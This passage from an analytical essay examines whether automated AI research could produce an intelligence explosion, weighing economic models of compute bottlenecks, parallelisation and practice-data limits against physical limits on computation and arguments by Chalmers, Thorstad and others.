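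Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough. The speed required depends on which tasks remain to be automated and how much computing power is available for the automated ones.

### Two kinds of AI progress

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli works out how fast automation has to be when AI companies keep the same chips and human staff. He separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. He assumes the tasks are complements.

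If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. If capability improves without efficiency, companies must spread the same computing power over more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress to have returns above 1. It can still occur if people keep some tasks at every date, as in Jones and Tonetti's baseline, provided the share of tasks they do shrinks fast enough.

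Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The efficiency figure is annual growth in efficiency (0.92) divided by annual growth in research staff (0.86), both in logarithmic units. Counting other research inputs could reverse the result by bringing this figure below 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research effort, including computing power for experiments, tripled every year. Tripling is growth of 1.10 in the same units, which would reduce the efficiency returns to 0.84.

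The capability estimate looks safer but depends on a strong assumption about how time horizons translate into automation. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days from 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he infers that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. With a doubling every 131 days, about 92% of the remaining human work would have been automated each year. That is hard to believe of companies whose staff more than doubled annually, so the true returns are probably lower.

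He also varied all the inputs over ranges that cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of them. His model includes only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, leaving out what they would need for experiments, which is the subject of a separate dispute.

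### Whether researchers can replace experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training trial models, and automating human tasks does not remove the need for chips to do this. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether more thinking could make up for fewer experiments. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt = A^φ × F^λ,

where φ describes how existing algorithms affect the search for new ones, λ allows for duplicated work, and F is research effort. F is a CES function of computing power for research and the number of researchers, human or artificial.

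If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1, effort can keep growing with the number of AI researchers even though computing power is fixed. Algorithms then explode if φ + λ is above 1, which is the condition for the basic software loop. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps effort, and algorithms explode only if φ alone is above 1. In that case a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

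To estimate σ, they study OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each company chose the cheapest combination of researchers and computing power for its research. A regression across companies and years can then estimate σ from how much each company's computing power per employee rose as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so computing power and researchers appear to be good substitutes. But companies train ever-larger models, and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeat the analysis, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments on models near the size of the largest current ones. The estimate is then −0.10. Their economic model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable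 from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

A made-up example shows how the same purchases can support opposite conclusions. Suppose wages stay constant, computing becomes ten times cheaper, and a company buys 380 times as much of it per employee. Purchases have risen far more than the price has fallen, which implies an elasticity of 2.58. But suppose the largest models have also become 1,000 times as big. An experiment on a model of that size costs 100 times as much as before, even with cheaper computing, and the same purchases cover only 0.38 times as many experiments per employee. The price of an experiment has risen a hundredfold and the number run has fallen by less than two thirds, which implies an elasticity of about 0.2.

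Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, and many of the wages are guesses from job postings and similar sources. The weakest figure is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set to a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, although it counts all training that didn't directly produce a public model as experiments.

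An error in the fraction would affect σ only if the error changed over time. The problem is worse in the version with experiments. Because research compute is always a third of training compute, the same numbers appear on both sides of the regression, so its almost perfect fit is partly automatic. As Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, this version also assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. If raw computing power were the right measure, however, adding training compute to the first regression should not have changed the result.

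### Cheaper experiments

Davidson, writing with Eth, replies that better algorithms also relieve the shortage of experiments. Algorithmic progress has made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI researchers could run more and more of them on the same chips. Eth and Davidson conclude that such workarounds could allow a runaway loop even though many experiments are expensive.

Whether this works depends on how large the experiments have to be. If an algorithm halves the computing power needed to match today's best model, researchers can run twice as many experiments at today's level. But it also improves the best model the company can train. If experiments must match the scale of that model, the gains cancel out. Whitfill and Wu assume this in the version of their analysis that includes experiments, so a fixed stock of chips always allows the same number of experiments.

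The reply is stronger if researchers also get better at learning from small experiments. If every fourfold improvement in algorithms allowed experiments to be half as large relative to the best model, the number of useful experiments would grow as the square root of A. Algorithms could then explode even if researchers and experiments were complements, but the returns to software research would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. None of the central estimates in the earlier table is that high. If every doubling of A instead halved the relative size of experiments, the threshold would go back to 1.

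Limited training compute could also make new algorithms less valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others in which algorithmic progress was faster for large models than for small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 increases capability from 10 to 100, and any further improvement in algorithms adds nothing. This may exaggerate the problem, because researchers might have favoured algorithms that suit large models precisely because they expected more chips. With a fixed number of chips, they would have had good reason to look for other kinds.

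### Dividing the work

Even with unlimited chips, a large number of researchers may not be able to work on the same problem at once. The equations for the software loop already account for some duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. But the equations set no limit on the speedup from adding researchers, so a million times as many make progress a thousand times as fast.

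Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers it unrealistic that adding researchers could speed up research without limit. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, then start again. He therefore assumes that useful research effort equals the smaller of two quantities: the supply of researchers, chips and other inputs, and the amount of work that people and machines can currently divide, coordinate and put back together.

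He uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools that raise the second quantity. One example is a good simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once. Another is software that lets many AI agents work together on a project. Better tools increase how much effort can be useful, so there may be no permanent limit to how fast research can go.

A simple version of the software loop can illustrate the three cases Trammell distinguishes. Suppose technology, A, starts at 1, each unit of useful effort adds one unit to A, and the supply of AI researchers grows as A².

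- If the ceiling on useful effort also grows as A² or faster, it never matters. A follows the square law and becomes infinite at t = 1.
- If the ceiling grows as A^1.5, faster than technology but more slowly than the supply of researchers, A still becomes infinite, but at t = 2.
- If the ceiling grows only in proportion to A, then A grows exponentially and there is no singularity.

In all three cases, the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of research. So evidence that algorithms have improved faster than research inputs isn't enough to predict an explosion.

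The ceiling exists partly because some steps have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments in parallel, but each training run is still a sequence of calculations. A company can't avoid this by testing every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that storing every possible version of a 10-trillion-parameter model would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

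Coordination is the other limit on automated research. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can plan different projects, learn from each other's results and combine them. Trammell expects them to do this better than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. Better coordination might raise the limit a great deal when machines replace people, but only once. Their similarity is also a weakness, because copies tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

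Trammell's ceiling rises as technology improves, so it can delay a singularity or leave its date unchanged, whereas a fixed generation time rules out a finite-time singularity. He says hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, for a fixed time and recording when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

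### Tasks without a reliable score

The software loop needs only one broad skill, finding better algorithms. AI systems can practise parts of this skill with little help, because a computer can measure whether a program runs faster or a model makes fewer errors. Success at running a company or winning an election is much harder to measure.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything, because AI systems become good at what they practise and the necessary practice data doesn't exist for most work. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The internet contains a huge amount of code, which is the actual product of programming, but for most other jobs it contains descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these with learning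 chess from commentary instead of games.

The usual answers are that AI could learn from fewer examples or create its own. Reed replies that learning faster from examples doesn't help if there are none, and that a simulation is useful only if someone can tell whether its results are right. Automatic scores can mislead even in programming. Reed reports that on one set of coding problems, the software's human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, a simulation can't reveal what customers will want before they have seen the product.

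Other abilities can still become infinite even if they depend only weakly on algorithms. If A is 1/(1 − t) and another ability grows as the tenth root of A, that ability also becomes infinite at t = 1, though it has only doubled by t = 0.999. It stays finite only if it has a ceiling or depends on an input that A can't replace. In Reed's argument, that input is experience of the real world, which accumulates only as fast as people put AI to use.

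Uneven progress could also stop the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI company whose models require two processes and suppose that AI can improve only one. If both processes use the same amount of computing power, making one infinitely efficient only halves the total computing power needed. The result is a temporary "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as reducing the cost of running a model, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test.

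Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and his examples don't show how far skills carry over from one kind of task to another. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI working on narrow problems might discover a method for learning quickly from new experience. Reed doubts that it could recognise such a method without varied real problems to test it on. His argument is stronger against an AI that improves in isolation than against companies whose models already have many users, because those users supply problems and corrections every day. Reed expects superintelligence to come eventually, but through gradual use of AI across the economy.

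### Measured effects on AI research

AI is already speeding up some AI research, but the published figures measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues collected the figures in the table. Anthropic develops the Claude models, including Mythos Preview.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity with AI | 1.4 to 2 times as high |
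| Anthropic | Its staff's own estimates of their productivity with Claude | About 4 times as high |
| Anthropic | Lines of code that each engineer added per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times as many |
| Anthropic | How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 |

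None of these directly measures how much faster algorithms improve. Workers may misjudge their own productivity, and more code isn't necessarily more progress. The OpenAI figure measures an input, and a share that rose 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. Anthropic has rated how far AI has automated 378 categories of its research work, but it published only totals, so outsiders can't use the ratings to test a model like Tadepalli's.

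Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to raise research productivity for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One extra point has historically required about 15% more training compute, and they assume that 15% more efficient algorithms would have the same effect. They also assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so that 15% more research eventually brings 15% more efficiency. Under these assumptions, progress can sustain itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.

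Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. They assume that productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, but think this figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

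Different assumptions could change the comparison with the 15% threshold in either direction. Another estimate has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold each year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, this would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough to meet it. But research requires more than researchers' time. If that time accounts for a third of the cost, roughly the share of salaries in one estimate of model training costs, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total research effort by only about 3% per point.

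The average could also hide a recent change. If AI had added nothing to productivity over the first eight of those 16 points, the figure for the last eight would be twice as large, about 18%. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for what AI companies spend on running AI researchers. They ask the companies to publish this, along with their spending on staff and experiments, and to test in randomised trials how much a more capable model adds to research.

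## Physical limits and what replaces the infinite value

A computer needs matter to store its bits and energy to change them, so a finite amount of each allows only a finite amount of computing. This rules out a literal infinity in several popular measures of technology, but we can't infer from it how far growth can go before it reaches a limit, or what happens next.

### The most a kilogram can compute

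Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one clearly distinguishable state to another, which is shorter for systems with more energy. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* uses this to show that a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) logical operations a second, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 10^(−34) joule-seconds. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules (E = mc²), which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise this limit, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

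Memory has a limit too, because a given amount of energy in a given volume allows only a finite number of distinguishable states. Lloyd estimates about 10^31 bits for a kilogram in a one-litre box. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a more general limit, proportional to a region's energy times its radius. This limit is much looser, at about 10^42 bits for the same box, but it doesn't depend on what the computer is made of.

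Under Rolf Landauer's limit, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^(−21) joules of heat, so a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. But the limit applies only to steps that destroy information. Lloyd explains that reversible steps, such as flipping a bit, need not release any heat in principle and are enough for any computation.

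A civilisation could collect more matter, but it can't expand faster than light. After t years, its territory fits inside a sphere with a radius of t light years, whose volume is proportional to t³. That volume grows at a relative rate of 3/t per year, which is 3% after a century and 0.3% after a millennium. So a quantity that needs a fixed amount of space per unit can't grow exponentially for ever.

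Even cubic growth has to end if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, because distant matter moves permanently out of reach. According to *Universal Limits on Computation*, this makes total future computing finite, and Moore's law could not continue for more than 600 years. *Computational capacity of the universe* puts the limit for all computing since the universe began at 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits.

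### Which measures have a physical limit

These limits apply to operations per second, stored bits and energy use. They also limit the number of any things that each need a minimum amount of these, such as AI researchers running at once.

Physical limits even cap how good software can be on a machine of fixed size. A machine with 10^31 bits can hold only finitely many different programs. If a measure gives every program a finite score, one of those scores is the highest. We can't tell from this argument how high the best score is, or whether anyone could find a program that achieves it.

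A shortage of bits or energy doesn't cap measures that can give a finite machine an infinite score, such as the mean time between failures, the odds of beating a fixed opponent and METR's time horizon. Physics might still prevent a machine from being perfectly reliable, but it would have to be for some other reason. Economic output is harder to classify. A finite region can hold only so many goods, but physics doesn't determine how much people value them, so the highest possible GDP can't be calculated from physics alone.

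### Too fast before it is too large

Growth of 2.3% a year multiplies a quantity by about ten every century. People use roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, which is 13 powers of ten more. At that growth rate, human energy use would reach the Sun's output in about 1,300 years.

If energy use started growing at the same 2.3% but followed the square law (r = 2), it would become infinite after 1/0.023 = 43.5 years. At x times the starting level, the growth rate would be x times 2.3%, and the next doubling would take 21.7/x years.

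| Multiple of starting level | Time the next doubling takes | Time left until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7 years | 43.5 years |
| 260 | 1 month | 2 months |
| 8,000 | 1 day | 2 days |
| 1.4 million | 8 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 2 × 10^13 (the Sun's output) | About 35 microseconds | About 70 microseconds |

At 1.4 million times the starting level, energy use would have to double in about eight minutes, the time light takes to travel from the Sun to the Earth, even though it would still be less than a ten-millionth of the Sun's output. Energy use would have stopped following the curve long before that, because nobody can double the world's power stations in a month.

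The sunlight that reaches the Earth sets a lower ceiling, at about 9,000 times present energy use, but growth is already implausibly fast at 260 times.

Ord expects a hyperbola to fail at an earlier date than an exponential, though not necessarily at a lower level. This example is consistent with that. If the square law held until it required energy use to double in a month, it would last 43 years and reach 260 times the starting level. The exponential would multiply energy use by only 2.7 in that time and would take about 240 years to reach the same level.

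### Singularities in physics

In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017) gives two examples of a singularity that showed physicists where a theory stopped applying. In an early model of the atom, electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the Sun. Circling electrons should lose energy as radiation, so the model implied that in far less than a second they would crash into the nucleus, where the attraction would be infinitely strong. Atoms last longer than that, and physicists replaced the model with quantum theory. General relativity gives a black hole a centre of infinite density, which physicists take as a placeholder for a theory they don't have yet.

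Hut concludes that predictions of a technological singularity are as wrong as predictions of singularities in physics, but his examples support only a weaker claim. The collapse predicted for the atom never happens, but the collapse into a black hole does, and matter falls in past the point of no return whatever is really at the centre. So a singularity in a growth model means that the model fails at some point, but it could fail before the explosion starts or near its end. Hut's main example from technology is Moore's law, which is exponential and has no singularity.

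Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)*, think people should take finite-time singularities more seriously. Like Johansen and Sornette, they read such a singularity as a sign that a change of regime is approaching. They analysed six long records of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They rejected exponential growth in all six, and a hyperbola usually fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential.

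This is good evidence that information technology sped up over the long run. It is much weaker evidence for the date of a singularity, for the same reason that fits to population history were weak evidence for one.

### A plateau, a faster exponential or a new cycle

A logistic curve begins like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling, and Ord suggests modelling the end of super-exponential growth in a similar way. For the square law, one suitable equation is

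dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K),

where K is the ceiling. While A is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and A follows a hyperbola. As A approaches K, that term falls to zero and growth stops.

Suppose A starts at 1, initially grows at 2.3% a year, and has a ceiling of 1,000. On the date when the hyperbola would become infinite, A is about 184. It reaches 500 less than three months later and 900 about seven weeks after that.

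The percentage growth rate would give little warning of the ceiling. In an ordinary logistic curve that rate falls from the start, but here it rises until A reaches half its ceiling, when less than one doubling remains.

Something other than physics may set the ceiling. Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits, and that the best possible neural network may be far below what other algorithms could achieve on the same hardware. Training data may also lack information that some skills require, or a system may become too complicated to improve further. An explosion could therefore end well short of perfect reasoning, and explosions that started from different kinds of AI could end at different levels.

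If something limits the percentage growth rate instead, such as a minimum generation time, hyperbolic growth turns into a faster exponential. That can't last either, because the volume reachable at the speed of light grows only as the cube of time. A process that avoided every other obstacle might grow hyperbolically, then exponentially, then as the cube of time, and finally level off.

Growth might also restart under new conditions. The physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West and their colleagues proposed this for cities in 2007, in a paper that Nagy and colleagues list among their examples of finite-time singularities. Wages, patents and similar measures tend to rise faster than a city's population, N, roughly as N^1.15. If a city spends part of this income on maintenance and the rest on growth, then

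dN/dt = aN^1.15 − bN,

where a and b are constants. A city large enough to grow at all has a singularity at a finite date. In practice it would run short of resources first, and would then stagnate or shrink unless a major innovation changed the constants and started a new cycle.

These innovations have to come faster and faster. The time from the start of a cycle to its singularity is roughly proportional to 1/N^0.15, where N is the starting population, so a cycle that starts with ten times as many people is only 71% as long. If every cycle started with ten times the population of the one before, infinitely many cycles would fit into about 3.4 times the length of the first. The singularity in population would then be replaced by a singularity in the rate of major innovations. To avoid this, the innovations would also have to lengthen the cycles or lower the growth exponent to 1 or below.

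The model's weak point is its assumption that extra income brings extra residents. That stopped being true of world population decades ago. A rich city can still attract people from elsewhere, but not all cities can do this at once.

### A proof from power and bandwidth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to turn physical limits into conditions that exclude blow-up. Their preprint starts from the inequality

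dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t).

Here I is capability and Φ describes how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. φ is the fastest improvement the hardware can support, which is the smallest of the limits set by electrical power, memory bandwidth and the bandwidth for moving data in and out. The power limit uses Landauer's figure for the energy needed to erase a bit.

Suppose that φ adds up to a finite total over any finite period, and that Φ(I) grows no faster than in proportion to I. Dividing by Φ(I) and integrating gives

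∫ dI/Φ(I) ≤ ∫ φ(t) dt.

The right-hand side is finite at every date. If *I* had become infinite, the left-hand side would be infinite, so *I* must still be finite. This is the earlier blow-up condition, adjusted for changing resources.

The proof is correct, but it depends on the assumption about Φ, because a limit on power alone doesn't exclude blow-up. If I starts at 1 and φ is constant at 0.5, then Φ(I) = I allows at most exponential growth. With Φ(I) = I² and the same power, the inequality allows a singularity at t = 2. The original disagreement is about whether feedback is that strong.

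Jafari and colleagues also assume a constant maximum gain in capability for each bit that the hardware processes. The software loop depends on better algorithms getting more out of each operation, which a constant gain per bit rules out unless the improvement appears in Φ. Including it there would make the condition on Φ harder to meet. The power limit also has a gap, because Landauer's minimum energy use doesn't apply to reversible steps.

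A more basic problem is that the preprint measures capability, on a logarithmic scale, by how close an AI's errors are to an irreducible minimum. This makes blow-up impossible by definition. If errors start at twice the minimum, capability can rise by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, even with unlimited power. The preprint also allows an agreed value in place of the true minimum. A system could then beat that value, and its capability would become infinite if its errors fell to zero, but this would only mean a perfect score on the benchmark.

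The preprint wrongly classes one of its worked cases as growth without blow-up. In that case, capital becomes infinite on a finite date and speeds up progress, while Φ(I) grows at most linearly with I. The equation dI/dt = I/(1 − t) has this form, and if I = 1 at t = 0, its solution is I = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The theorem excludes blow-up only while resources stay finite.

The safety test proposed by Jafari and colleagues could also give false reassurance. It lets an operator certify that there will be no singularity partly because a statistical test has not found an elasticity above 1. With noisy data, such a test will often miss an elasticity that is above 1.

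### Singularities that don't need an infinity

The argument that there will be no singularity because nothing can become infinite works only against someone who predicts an infinity. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers takes the four-year series of speed doublings and adds a 10% gain in intelligence to each, so that both speed and intelligence would grow without limit. He accepts that the laws of physics rule this out, and defends a different thesis.

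According to that thesis, human-level AI will arrive within centuries, AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, and within further decades there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers adds that a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop any of this.

He claims only that human brains are unlikely to be near the limit of what is physically possible. That seems right at least for raw speed, since common estimates put the brain's speed more than 10^30 times below Lloyd's limit for its mass.

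The thesis doesn't require machines to get faster. If each generation took two years and was 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would multiply by ten in about 48 years, assuming it can be meaningfully measured this way.

Unlimited growth requires percentage gains that don't shrink too quickly. If they fell from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, infinitely many gains would produce a total increase of only about 21%.

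*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) focuses on these growth assumptions. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, and he doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. But he argues that its advocates need strong evidence that rapid growth would continue through several orders of magnitude, because quantities such as world population have grown rapidly and then levelled off.

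He also argues that ideas in AI research will probably get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent far more on research.

This is a much better objection than the one about infinity, because it also applies to finite growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Capping growth at a thousandfold would remove the infinity but change only the last three days of the forecast. If the growth rate fell after the first doubling, however, the explosion would not happen.

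Thorstad's evidence still doesn't refute Chalmers. Thorstad says that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, and calculates that a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% a year. But he also calculates that it would take only 20 years with a doubling every two years, which is well within Chalmers's timetable. Falling research productivity doesn't rule out an explosion either. Moore's law continued despite an 18-fold fall in research productivity because research inputs grew, and supporters of the software loop expect AI to supply the additional inputs. Thorstad's argument is a good reason for low confidence in an explosion until someone shows that this would work, but it doesn't identify a ceiling.

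### From a rising trend to unlimited capability

The opposite mistake is to infer from a hyperbolic trend in some measure that capability will become unlimited. Thorstad mentions the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents grew by a factor of 33 million in fifty years. That is 25 doublings, one every two years, as in Moore's law. He asks what notion of intelligence could make the claim true and still support the predictions people want to draw from it.

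Some tasks also benefit very little from more computing. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that started from an unfair position, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days.

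Elsewhere, current technology is far below the physical limits. A leading AI chip performs around 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Even if each of these counts as 1,000 logical operations, the chip is still almost 110 doublings below Lloyd's limit for a one-kilogram computer. Lloyd stresses that engineers may never reach this limit, but even if they could reach only a trillionth of a trillionth of it, almost 30 doublings would remain.

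Twenty doublings produce about a millionfold increase. A company with 1,000 AI researchers would end up with about a billion, but the same increase in the precision of weather measurements would extend the forecast by only 40 days.
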